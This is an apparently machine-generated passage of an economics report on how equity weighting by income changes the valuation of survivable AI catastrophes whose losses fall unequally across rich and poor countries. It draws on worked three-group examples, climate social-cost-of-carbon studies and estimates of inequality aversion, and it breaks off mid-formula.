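# Equity-weighted valuation of AI catastrophes short of extinction when damage is unequal across countries

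## AI catastrophes short of extinction and the growth-versus-risk question

A sub-extinction catastrophe is a global disaster that causes very large losses of income or life but leaves humanity alive. Economists studying the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly modelled human extinction, and have asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Unlike extinction, a disaster that people survive can harm some countries far more than others, so how bad it is judged to be depends partly on how one compares losses between rich and poor countries.

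Suppose that two such catastrophes each cost the world $15 trillion, one mostly in rich countries and the other mostly in poorer ones. How bad is each, compared with the other and with extinction? A plain sum of dollars makes the two equal, but equity weighting makes the second worse because it counts a dollar lost by a poor person as a greater loss than a dollar lost by a rich one. The table sets out both cases with illustrative figures for a simplified world of three income groups, where everyone consumes exactly what they earn.

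| Group | People | Yearly consumption per person | Loss in the rich-country catastrophe | Loss in the poor-country catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1 billion | $60,000 | $12.0 trillion (20%) | $1.8 trillion (3%) |
| Middle | 5 billion | $8,000 | $2.8 trillion (7%) | $12.0 trillion (30%) |
| Poor | 2 billion | $2,000 | $0.2 trillion (5%) | $1.2 trillion (30%) |
| World | 8 billion | $13,000 | $15.0 trillion (14%) | $15.0 trillion (14%) |

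The percentages are loss shares, the fraction of its consumption that each group loses. In the rich-country catastrophe, a person in the top group loses $12,000 and has $48,000 left. In the poor-country catastrophe, a person in the bottom group loses $600 and has $1,400 left.

### Where researchers draw the line

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey of AI dangers, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a geographically widespread harm "catastrophic" if it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. People can count as affected if they lose a job or live under a new surveillance state. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) instead requires that more than a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, die within five years. A purely economic collapse would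 never meet that threshold.

In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe large enough to meet this test is by 2100. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Both figures include the chance of extinction, as well as of catastrophes that people survive.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold for catastrophe, such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The researchers caution that these averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

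A dollar threshold also makes a loss in a rich country more likely to count than a proportionally equal loss in a poor one. A country of 40 million people living on $2,000 a year could lose its entire consumption of $80 billion without reaching the $100 billion threshold, while a loss of less than 0.2% of the rich group's consumption would cross it.

The upper boundary is also difficult to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, and deliberately proposes no numerical cut-off. The paper distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether societies can recover, since a very long collapse may still end. A permanent collapse can count as existential even if people survive, because the term covers the lasting destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction.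 The definition of a sub-extinction catastrophe used here depends only on whether humanity survives, so the length of recovery has to be estimated separately.

### How AI could cause one

**Economic or financial collapse.** AI could displace workers faster than economies create new jobs, or help criminals and hostile states cripple a country's financial system. Grey and Segerie describe both. PDI's *Modeling ghost GDP* follows AI's effects on work in the United States through household debt, corporate credit, share prices, pensions and public budgets. It estimates that $15–18 trillion is at risk even in its mildest scenario, in which there is no net job loss but many jobs become gig work. That total covers debts and asset values, so it is a different quantity from the $15 trillion of lost consumption in the table.

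**Conflict.** Armed forces already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the pressure to hand decisions to AI may be strongest in the military. Military errors could spread. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues warned of AI failures with "cascading geopolitical consequences". The Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026, summarised in Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), lists AI in military decision-making among the five biggest risk factors facing humanity, alongside weapons of mass destruction.

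An AI system that helps run a power grid or payment network could introduce an error that spreads to everything connected to it, and attackers could use AI-written malware to cause the same damage deliberately. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would most likely cause a major AI harm event, forecasters most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The institute defined such an event as one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. These forecasts are evidence about where a catastrophe may start, but much weaker evidence that it would become global.

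One route to catastrophe can lead to another, as when a cyberattack on banks causes a financial crisis. Countries also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that the harm would fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on exports made with cheap labour. They infer this from known vulnerabilities and do not measure losses.

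### Utility and the value of a year of life

Economists compare a rich person's loss with a poor person's using utility, a number that represents how well off someone is. Utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which is called diminishing marginal utility. A dollar matters more to someone living on a few hundred dollars a year, who needs it for food, than to someone spending $60,000 a year, who would hardly miss it.

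The growth-versus-risk literature usually writes utility as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption, γ is the curvature of utility and ū is a constant that fixes how good it is to be alive at all. When γ equals 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. An extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to utility. With γ = 1, a dollar is therefore worth 30 times as much to someone living on $2,000 as to someone living on $60,000, and with γ = 2 it is worth 900 times as much. An equity weight turns such a ratio into a multiplier on each person's losses.

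Those ratios apply to the loss of a single dollar. Large losses do more damage than the ratios imply because each dollar lost makes the next one matter more. Under logarithmic utility, losing $600 reduces the utility of the person on $2,000 about 35 times as much as that of the person on $60,000.

Extinction destroys lives as well as consumption, so comparing it with an economic loss requires putting a monetary value on lives. Economists infer this value from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, explains that if people will pay some amount to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a statistical life is 1,000 times that amount. A payment of $10,000 would imply a value of $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use.

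Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, converts this into a value per year. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a life valued at $10 million has years worth about $250,000 each. Average consumption in Jones's calculation is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. That multiple is the value of a life-year. In the notation above it is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

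the utility of a whole year alive, divided by the year's consumption priced at what its last dollar is worth. The multiple exceeds one for the average American because the dollars that keep a person fed are worth far more than the last ones spent.

Applying the multiple of six to everyone in the three-group world, where yearly consumption is $104 trillion, would value one lost year of all human life at $624 trillion, about 42 times either $15 trillion catastrophe. But six is the multiple for Americans, and the formula gives a different one for poor countries. For someone on $2,000 a year, one-twentieth of the American average, logarithmic utility makes a life-year worth about three years' consumption. With γ = 2 and the same American starting point, the multiple is about −0.65, which would mean the person is better off dead.

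People who live on $2,000 a year plainly do not think their lives have negative value. That result is an artefact of fitting a curve to one rich country and extending it to incomes where nobody checked it. Jones notes an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since a person would surely give up that consumption in order to live and consume it. The problem hardly arises in a model of average Americans, but it is serious for any comparison between extinction and losses in poor countries, because the same γ that gives more weight to a poor person's dollar can also give that person's life a negative value.

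### What growth-versus-risk models ask

A growth-versus-risk model is used to calculate how much danger a society should accept from a technology that would also make it richer. In Jones's version, a planner chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Every extra year raises consumption but brings another chance that everybody dies. The result is an acceptable extinction risk, the highest probability of extinction at which the planner would still use AI for growth. This threshold depends heavily on γ.

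The planner decides for N people who all consume the same amount. Because N multiplies both the gain from growth and the loss from extinction, it cancels, and the problem reduces to one representative person's choice. That person either lives and is richer or dies and has a utility of zero. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines spending on safety and again uses a "representative agent" who faces one hazard, extinction.

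Later models extend other parts of the analysis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that faster technological development can also lower risk by bringing safety technologies sooner and making a planner wealthy enough to pay for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the planner with firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work), but the danger they analyse is still "doom".

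The growth-versus-risk models include extinction but leave out disasters that people survive. The usual formula for social welfare can account for both. As given in the Australian Treasury lecture, it multiplies utility at each point in time by a survival term, which equals one while humanity exists and zero afterwards, and adds up the results. A catastrophe short of extinction lowers consumption for a period, while extinction permanently sets the survival term to zero.

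Jones's framework could quite easily include deaths from catastrophes short of extinction. Its planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds of dying. Jones concedes that many people feel the two differ. Lost income is harder to add because the utility lost depends on whose income falls.

The other omission is the difference between countries. Jones observes that people in the poorest countries should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth so much to them. This assumes the growth would reach them. A post from the funder Coefficient Giving argues that Mali and every other economy behind the technological frontier will probably be left behind at first, while the leading economies automate. A model with one average person cannot represent the choice facing such a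 country, which would bear the full risk of extinction but receive a smaller part of the gain.

A repeat literature search in December 2026 found no published study that combines an AI disaster humanity survives, unequal losses across countries, equity weights, a comparison with extinction, and the effect on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner come closest. They include a parameter for inequality aversion in their welfare function but set it aside before calculating anything, and say that this may understate the consequences of a misaligned AI. Their analysis also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which are the likelier sources of a survivable disaster. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) covers all catastrophic risks of human origin together and values everyone equally regardless of wealth, but it counts expected years of human survival and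 does not weight income losses by country. The combined calculations for the three-group world are therefore this report's own, built from these separate pieces, and no published estimate supports their totals.

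## How equity weights change the total of an unequal loss

A plain sum of dollar losses depends mostly on the losses of the richest people. In the three-group world, the rich group is an eighth of humanity but accounts for 58% of consumption, so a 1% loss of consumption in that group adds more to the total than a 1% loss among everyone else combined. Equity weights change this by adjusting each person's loss before it is added to the total.

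### Deriving the weight

The weight comes from the utility function in the previous section. People who survive a catastrophe keep ū, the constant value of being alive, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η).

The parameter is now written η, for inequality aversion, instead of γ. A utilitarian calculation gives the two the same value.

A small loss of x dollars lowers a person's utility by x × c^(−η). Utility has no natural unit, so economists convert it back into money. They divide by c_ref^(−η), which is what one dollar adds to the utility of someone at the reference income, c_ref. The loss becomes

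x × (c_ref / c)^η,

and the second factor is the equity weight. The reference income here is the world average, $13,000 in the three-group world. With η = 1, a person on $2,000 has a weight of 13,000 / 2,000 = 6.5, and a person on $60,000 has a weight of 0.22. With η = 2 the weights are the squares of these, 42.25 and 0.05. A different reference income would multiply every total by the same factor and leave the ranking of disasters unchanged.

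### Three disasters with the same dollar cost

The table applies the weights to three illustrative disasters. Each costs $15.6 trillion, or 15% of the world's yearly consumption of $104 trillion. Disaster A takes the largest share of consumption from the poor, B takes 15% from everyone, and C takes the largest share from the rich.

| Group | Weight, η = 1 | Weight, η = 2 | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C |
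|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich ($60,000) | 0.22 | 0.05 | $6.0 trillion (10%) | $9.0 trillion (15%) | $12.0 trillion (20%) |
| Middle ($8,000) | 1.63 | 2.64 | $8.0 trillion (20%) | $6.0 trillion (15%) | $3.4 trillion (8.5%) |
| Poor ($2,000) | 6.50 | 42.25 | $1.6 trillion (40%) | $0.6 trillion (15%) | $0.2 trillion (5%) |
| Unweighted total | | | $15.6 trillion | $15.6 trillion | $15.6 trillion |
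| Weighted total, η = 1 | | | $24.7 trillion | $15.6 trillion | $9.4 trillion |
| Weighted total, η = 2 | | | $89.0 trillion | $41.6 trillion | $18.0 trillion |

In disaster A with η = 1, the poor group's $1.6 trillion loss counts as $10.4 trillion, the middle group's $8 trillion as $13 trillion, and the rich group's $6 trillion as $1.3 trillion. The poor group bears a tenth of the dollar loss but 42% of the weighted loss. With η = 2, its share of the weighted loss rises to 76%.

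A weighted total expresses the harm in dollars that are each worth what a dollar is worth to someone living on $13,000. It is not an amount that anyone has lost or could pay.

### Why an equal percentage loss keeps its total when η = 1

Disaster B has the same total with and without weights at η = 1, and this is true for any distribution of income. Let group i have N_i people who each consume c_i and lose the share d_i. Let N be the world's population and c̄ its average consumption. The unweighted loss is the sum of N_i × c_i × d_i over all groups. With η = 1, each group's loss is multiplied by c̄ / c_i, so that c_i cancels:

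Σ N_i × (c̄ / c_i) × c_i × d_i = c̄ × Σ N_i × d_i = (N × c̄) × (Σ N_i × d_i / N).

The first bracket is world consumption, and the second is the average loss share with each person weighted equally. The unweighted total is also world consumption times an average loss share, but that average weights each dollar of consumption equally, so the rich group's loss share dominates. Weighting with η = 1 therefore replaces a dollar-weighted average with a people-weighted one.

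In disaster A, the average loss share is 15% when weighted by dollars and 23.75% when weighted by people. With η = 1, the equity-weighted total is the people-weighted average multiplied by world consumption, so A's total is 23.75% of $104 trillion, or $24.7 trillion. In B everyone loses 15%, so the two averages are equal. In C the people-weighted average is about 9%. Setting η = 1 is convenient in practice because calculating the weighted total requires only world consumption and each country's population and percentage loss, without knowing how rich each country is.

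With η = 2 the cancellation is incomplete. Even disaster B grows to 2.67 times its dollar cost, because the same percentage loss now does more harm to a poor person than to a rich one, and because most people in the three-group world live on less than the average and so have weights above one. This growth applies to anything that people bear in proportion to income, including the cost of a precaution financed by an equal percentage levy. Comparing A and C with B, rather than with their own dollar cost, therefore better shows what the unequal distribution of a disaster adds. A is 1.6 times as bad as B with η = 1 and 2.1 times as bad with η = 2. C is 0.60 times as bad as B with η = 1 and 0.43 times as bad with η = 2.

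### How the effect depends on the income elasticity of damage

Real disasters strike about 200 countries, and listing a loss share for each is often impossible. Climate economists summarise the pattern with the income elasticity of damage, ξ, which is the percentage by which a country's dollar loss per person rises when its income is one percent higher. If ξ is above 1, the rich lose a larger percentage of their income than the poor. If ξ = 1, everyone loses the same percentage. If ξ = 0, everyone loses the same number of dollars, which is a much larger percentage for the poor. If ξ is negative, the poor lose more dollars than the rich.

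*The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two equally large groups, one consuming $4,000 per person and the other $40,000. Climate damage takes 5% of their combined consumption, or $2,200 for each pair of people, one from each group. With ξ = 1, the poorer person loses $200 and the richer one $2,000. With ξ = 0, each loses $1,100. With ξ = −1, the poorer person loses $2,000, half of their consumption, and the richer one loses $200. If these two groups were the whole world, the equity-weighted loss with η = 1 would be $2,200 for ξ = 1, $6,655 for ξ = 0 and $11,110 for ξ = −1.

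A general formula is available if incomes are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve. Let μ be the mean and σ² the variance of log income, and let a person on income c lose k × c^ξ dollars. For a lognormal income, the average of c^a is exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). The average unweighted loss is therefore

k × exp(ξμ + ξ²σ²/2).

Weighting multiplies each loss by (c̄ / c)^η, so the average weighted loss is c̄^η times the average of k × c^(ξ−η). Since c̄ = exp(μ + σ²/2), dividing the weighted loss by the unweighted one removes both k and μ. The ratio, which can be called the amplification, is

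exp[(σ²/2) × η × (1 + η − 2ξ)].

Weighting raises the total only if ξ is below (1 + η)/2. That threshold is 1 when η = 1, in line with the result for disaster B, and 1.5 when η = 2. Disaster C hits the rich hardest, but its loss shares correspond to a ξ of about 1.4, just under the threshold at η = 2, so weighting still raises its total from $15.6 trillion to $18.0 trillion. Disaster A corresponds to a ξ of roughly 0.6.

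When the comparison is with a loss of the same dollar size that takes an equal percentage from everyone, the ratio simplifies to exp[σ² × η × (1 − ξ)]. For any positive η, this ratio is above 1 when ξ is less than 1 and below 1 when ξ is greater than 1.

The table gives the amplification for two variances. The first, σ² = 1, is close to the variance of log income in the three-group world, which is 0.98. The second, about 1.33, is the variance of log income across the 132 countries listed in *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025). Adjusted for local prices, incomes in that list run from $1,135 per person in the Central African Republic to $130,373 in Luxembourg.

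| Income elasticity of damage (ξ) | σ² = 1, η = 1 | σ² = 1, η = 2 | σ² = 1.33, η = 1 | σ² = 1.33, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 14 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 20 | 3.8 | 54 |
| −1 | 7.4 | 148 | 14 | 773 |

The figure of 1.33 is probably too high for differences between countries, because it gives Luxembourg the same weight as India. The formula needs the variance across people, and over a third of the world's people live in China and India, which are both near the middle of the range. However, the figure leaves out inequality within countries, and including it would raise the figure.

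The size of a catastrophe limits how unequal it can be, because people cannot lose more than they have. The largest numbers in the table therefore cannot apply to a very large catastrophe. If a loss of $15.6 trillion fell in equal dollar amounts on everyone in the three-group world (ξ = 0), each person would lose $1,950, and the poor would have $50 a year left. With ξ = −1, the poor would have to lose about $4,750 each, more than twice what they have. Climate economists can consider such low elasticities because the damage they study is usually a few percent of consumption. In a catastrophe that destroys 15% of world consumption, the poorest group already loses 45% of its consumption at an elasticity of 0.5.

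### Correcting for large losses

An equity weight values every lost dollar at the same rate as the first, so it understates large losses. In *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007) derive the weight for the damage from one extra tonne of emissions and warn that this approximation is unlikely to hold for large changes.

The exact utility loss is the difference between u(c) and u(c × (1 − d)). Dividing it by the approximate loss gives a correction factor that depends only on the loss share d and on η:

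[1 − (1−d)^(1−η)] / [(1−η) × d].

With η = 1 this becomes −ln(1−d) / d, and with η = 2 it becomes 1 / (1−d).

| Loss share (d) | Correction, η = 1 | Correction, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 10.00 |

With η = 1, multiplying each group's weighted loss by its own factor raises disaster A from $24.7 trillion to $29.2 trillion, B from $15.6 trillion to $16.9 trillion, and C from $9.4 trillion to $10.0 trillion. With η = 2, the corrected totals are $139.4 trillion for A, $49.0 trillion for B and $19.4 trillion for C. That total for A exceeds the world's yearly consumption because it is measured in dollars as valued by someone on $13,000, and each dollar the poor lose counts for far more than one of those dollars. The correction also widens the gap between disasters. With η = 2, A goes from 2.1 to 2.8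 times as bad as B.

Averaging losses within a group can hide much of the harm, because equity weighting treats a loss as worse when it is concentrated on fewer people. Suppose that in disaster A half of the poor lose 80% of their consumption and the other half lose nothing. The group's average loss is still 40% and its dollar loss $1.6 trillion. With η = 2, however, its corrected loss triples from $113 trillion to $338 trillion. With η = 1, it rises by 58%.

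Both correction factors grow without limit as the loss share approaches 100%, because the utility function has no lower bound. In practice, people who lose nearly everything will either receive help or die, and deaths need a separate value. Results for losses above about 90% therefore depend more on the choice of utility function than on the disaster.

### What climate economists found when they applied weights

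The closest worked examples are estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide (or, in some studies, of carbon). This damage differs between countries, and economists have estimated it both with and without equity weights.

Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol used FUND, a climate-economy model that divides the world into 16 regions. They ran it for five scenarios of economic and population growth, mostly with η = 1. In the slow-growth A2 scenario, weighting changed the sign of the result. With future welfare discounted by 3% a year, the unweighted figure was −$2.4 per tonne of carbon, a small net benefit from emissions, while the weighted figure was +$2.5, a net harm. The sign changed because fairly small damages in sub-Saharan Africa received a very high weight and outweighed gains elsewhere. Changing the reference income only rescales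 the total, so it could not cause or undo this reversal.

Weighting can also make the total look better. In a faster-growing scenario called A1B, with the same discounting, the model again predicted a net benefit, and weighting with the world average as the reference income raised it from $3.8 to $5.9 per tonne. When a disaster produces winners as well as losers, the effect of weighting depends on the incomes of both groups.

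The study also shows how easily the choice of reference income can mislead readers. In scenario A1B with no discounting of future welfare, the unweighted cost was $26.3 per tonne. The weighted cost was $50.3 with world-average income as the reference, $269.4 with American income and $3.4 with that of sub-Saharan Africa. The same calculation could therefore support the claim that weights double the damage or that they multiply it by ten. Anthoff and colleagues prefer the income of the country that will use the figure, because that country can then compare it directly with its own costs.

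They also found an error in earlier estimates. The older method converted each future year's damage to world-average income, then discounted it at a rate based on each region's growth. It should have based the rate on the growth of world-average income instead. In A1B the error gave $26.2 instead of $50.3, which would have suggested that weighting made no difference. Any calculation that spreads a catastrophe's losses over several years could contain the same error.

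Using regional average incomes also introduces error, because the average hides the poor countries within a region. When Anthoff and colleagues corrected for national incomes, the A1B cost at 1% discounting rose from $47.0 to $62.5 if inequality within regions stays as it is, to $50.6 if it gradually disappears by 2300, and to $96.9 if it widens. These corrections assume that everyone in a region suffers the same dollar damage. If damage were instead proportional to income, using national data would make no difference with η = 1.

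The same thing happens in the three-group world. If a researcher had data only for "the rich" and "everyone else", the second group would be 7 billion people with an average of $6,286. Before the large-loss correction, the weighted total for disaster A would fall from $24.7 trillion to $21.2 trillion with η = 1, and from $89.0 trillion to $41.3 trillion with η = 2. Merging the two poorer groups would therefore leave out more than half of the measured harm when η = 2.

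More recent models work at the level of countries. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) added weights to GIVE, one of the three models behind the American government's estimate of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They set η at 1.4, a value suggested in federal guidance at the time, and used the median American income as the reference. They then compared estimates with and without the weights, treating risk and time the same way in both. Weighting raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The increase was roughly fourfold to tenfold for η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25-fold for η = 2. With very low discounting of future welfare, the weighted cost passed $1,300 per tonne.

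Much of that increase comes from using the American median as the reference income. The median American is richer than about 90% of the world's population, so nearly everyone else has a weight above one. If world-average income were, for illustration, a third of the American median, using it as the reference would divide every weight by 3^1.4, or about 4.7, and reduce the eightfold increase to 1.7-fold. The larger figure is still the right one for comparing climate damage with costs that typical Americans pay, since those costs have a weight of one. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference income to choosing units and stress that costs and benefits must use the same reference.

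In these climate studies, η also determines how much less a dollar matters to future people who are richer than people today. Raising η therefore gives less weight to future damage and more weight to the poor. Prest and colleagues found that the social cost of carbon first falls and then rises as η goes up. In the A1B scenario at 1% discounting, Anthoff and colleagues found that cutting η from 1 to 0.5 more than tripled the cost, from $47.0 to $153.7. The three disasters above each happen within a single year, so this second effect does not change their totals.

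### Does the distribution matter more than the size?

Budolfson and colleagues' model, NICE, divides each of 12 world regions into five income groups and calculates the carbon price that would maximise global welfare. They varied ξ within regions from −1 to +1. In the model's standard damage estimates, a typical region loses about 4% of output at 4 °C of warming and 8% at 6 °C. They also replaced these estimates with two catastrophic versions, one in which half of all output is lost at 6 °C and another in which half is lost at 4 °C.

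When inequality aversion (η) was above one, changing who bore the damage moved the best carbon price more than adding either catastrophe did. Adding a catastrophe hardly changed the price when the income elasticity of damage (ξ) was −1. With future welfare discounted at 2% a year, a higher η lowered the best carbon price if damage was proportional to income, but raised it if the poor lost the most.

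This is strong evidence that distribution can matter a great deal, but it does not show that the size of a catastrophe is secondary. In the model, a planner who sees the poor suffering cuts emissions early, so the world never gets hot enough for the catastrophe to occur. Budolfson and colleagues point out that if actual policy were too weak, the damage could be large and could depend heavily on the assumed version. When nobody has prevented a sudden AI failure, both size and distribution affect the total. Budolfson and colleagues also note that ξ had received little empirical study, so their range of −1 to +1 rests on a general finding that climate change hurts the poor disproportionately, rather than on direct measurements.

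Uncertainty further increases the combined effect of unequal incomes and unequal damage. *Risk, Inequality, and Climate Change* (Bernstein, Dennig and colleagues, 2022) extends the same model to a planner who does not know how severe the damage will be. Unequal damage added $117 per ton to the best carbon tax, and about a tenth of that came from the interaction of risk and inequality. If poor people are more exposed, the worst outcomes are also the most unequal, and milder outcomes do not reduce inequality enough to compensate. An estimate that averages over possible catastrophes leaves out this interaction if it uses the same total loss and the same loss shares for each one.

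### Disaster losses measured as well-being

*Unbreakable* (2016), a World Bank report from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery, makes similar calculations for floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries. It puts the average damage to buildings, equipment and other assets at $327 billion a year and, using η = 1.5, the resulting loss of well-being at $520 billion, about 60% more. The poorest fifth of people in each country bear 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the well-being losses.

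The 2005 floods in Mumbai, which destroyed assets worth 35 billion rupees, illustrate the steps. GFDRR first estimated how much income people would lose while they rebuilt and how much of it government aid would replace, which gave a fall in consumption of 39 billion rupees. Poor households were 71% more likely than the average household to have been flooded, and surveys found that they lost about 60% more than others relative to their wealth. GFDRR then adjusted the total for this and for how few people bore most of the loss, which raised it to 60 billion rupees. Most of the increase from 35 to 60 billion rupees therefore came from how the loss was distributed. The estimate leaves out deaths.

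Weighting can also reverse a decision about whom to protect. GFDRR compared two programmes that would each reduce the share of people exposed to disasters by 5%. Protecting only the poorest fifth in each country would save $7 billion of assets a year but $40 billion of well-being. Protecting only the other four-fifths would save $19 billion of assets and $22 billion of well-being. Judging the programmes by well-being instead of assets therefore favours protecting the poorest fifth.

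Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues (2025) update these estimates for 132 countries, again with η = 1.5, and simulate how long households take to recover. They find a larger overall effect, with each dollar of destroyed assets doing as much harm as an evenly shared $2 fall in national consumption. In their estimates, the poorest fifth account for 9% of asset losses and 33% of well-being losses. Low-income countries lose 67% more well-being per dollar of damage than high-income countries. They attribute this gap to things that tend to accompany wealth, such as formal jobs, access to banking and wider social protection.

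Neither World Bank study weights losses between countries, although both produce global results. Each expresses a country's loss as a fall in that country's own consumption, so a dollar of well-being loss counts the same in Mali as in Germany. In the 2025 results, a dollar of destroyed assets causes $2.70 of well-being loss in Mali and $1.36 in Germany, a twofold difference. But income per person is 26 times as high in Germany. Applying the studies' own η of 1.5 to that gap would make each dollar of well-being loss in Mali count a further 135 times as much as one in Germany. With η = 1, it would count 26 times as much.

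## How strong the weights should be, and the case against using them

Raising η from 1 to 2 increases the equity-weighted total for disaster A from $24.7 trillion to $89.0 trillion, so the valuation depends heavily on how η is chosen. Researchers have inferred η from attitudes to risk, tax schedules, surveys, foreign aid and ethical principles. Their estimates range from below 0.5 to above 2, and some economists would use no weights at all.

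### Where estimates of η come from

One way to estimate η is from how people treat risks to their own income. Suppose a coin toss would either double or halve someone's consumption for life. With η = 1 the two outcomes balance, because utility is then the logarithm of consumption, which rises as much when consumption doubles as it falls when consumption halves. A person who refuses the toss has an η above 1. A utilitarian can use the same number to compare different people, since it describes how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer.

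Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek do not accept that step. In *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, they stress that risk aversion is a preference researchers can measure, while inequality aversion is a judgement about how consumption should be divided. They leave out studies based only on risk and review 24 others, which contain 435 estimates.

Many of these estimates use a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun. A dollar travels from a person with $5,000 to a person with $1,000 in a leaky bucket, so only part of it arrives. How much leakage would still leave the transfer worthwhile? If s is the share that arrives, the break-even point is

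s = (poorer person's income / richer person's income)^η.

Someone who would tolerate losing up to 80 cents of the dollar has an η of 1, because the remaining 20 cents matches the ratio of the two incomes. A limit of 55 cents implies an η of about 0.5, and a limit of 96 cents implies an η of 2.

Tax systems provide indirect evidence about η. Progressive taxes discourage some work, and economists can calculate how averse to inequality a government would have to be to choose its tax schedule despite that effect. Another method assumes that a fair tax takes the same amount of utility from everyone. If η were 1, such a tax would take the same percentage of everyone's income, so rates that rise with income imply an η above 1.

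Most estimates of η based on a country's whole tax system or income distribution lie between 1 and 2. Estimates based on a transfer from an identified person or country are usually below 1. Del Campo and colleagues find little support for values above 3.

Foreign aid seems the most relevant evidence for a global catastrophe because it concerns inequality between countries, but the evidence is limited. Del Campo and colleagues' own estimates, which run from 0.52 to 0.74, all rest on one study of education funding in Zambia, where about 90% of the money failed to arrive. They list losses of only 8% and 15% from a separate study of World Bank aid. The method also assumes that donors knew about the leakage and found it barely tolerable.

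A deeper problem with using aid to set η is that a low estimate may show that donors care less about foreigners, rather than that a dollar does less for them. A dollar helps a Zambian family just as much whoever provides it. One survey that asked people to choose between global income distributions, without naming a donor, produced values of η between 2 and 3.

Ethical principles give ranges for η instead of a single number. If any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as the first person stays richer, η must be above 0. Under a stronger principle, taking some percentage of a rich person's consumption to raise a poor person's by the same percentage also counts as an improvement. This principle requires an η above 2, and a weaker version requires at least 1. Most of the principles that Del Campo and colleagues review point to an η of 1 or more, and none of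 them rules out very high values.

The evidence therefore supports values of about 1 to 2 for judging how bad a loss is, while values near 0.5 describe how rich countries actually treat poor ones. Even the higher range depends on what Del Campo and colleagues call a "heroic assumption", that existing policies reflect what people think is right. Nearly all the studies also come from developed countries, so researchers have hardly asked the people who would lose most in disaster A.

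### A survey of the British public

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked the public how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone worse off. In August 2025 YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then rated how important it is to move someone else up by one point from different starting levels, with the move from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median answer was 80 for the move from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10.

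Layard and Oparina summarise these answers with a parameter, α, which plays the same mathematical role for life satisfaction that η plays for income. Their median estimate is 0.48, and alternative treatments of the data give 0.39 to 0.62. The task was difficult, and 21% of respondents said that the questions made no sense to them. Among this group α was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who found the questions completely clear. The public's real aversion to inequality may therefore be higher than 0.48. However, the scale stopped at 100, so nobody could rate a later step above the first, which may have pushed the estimate up.

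The type of survey question also matters. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a survey by Cooper and colleagues that offered 300 British adults gambles over life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 on the life satisfaction scale is worth 100, the gambles imply that moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12, compared with more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey.

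Layard and Oparina's 0.48 is an estimate of α, which is how much less an extra unit of well-being should count when it goes to someone who is already doing well. It is not an estimate of η, which in the utilitarian calculation used here describes how much less an extra dollar adds to the well-being of a richer person. A utilitarian would set α to zero and still use a positive η.

Someone who accepts both ideas should combine them. The value of an extra dollar then falls, for each 1% rise in income, by

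η + α × e percent,

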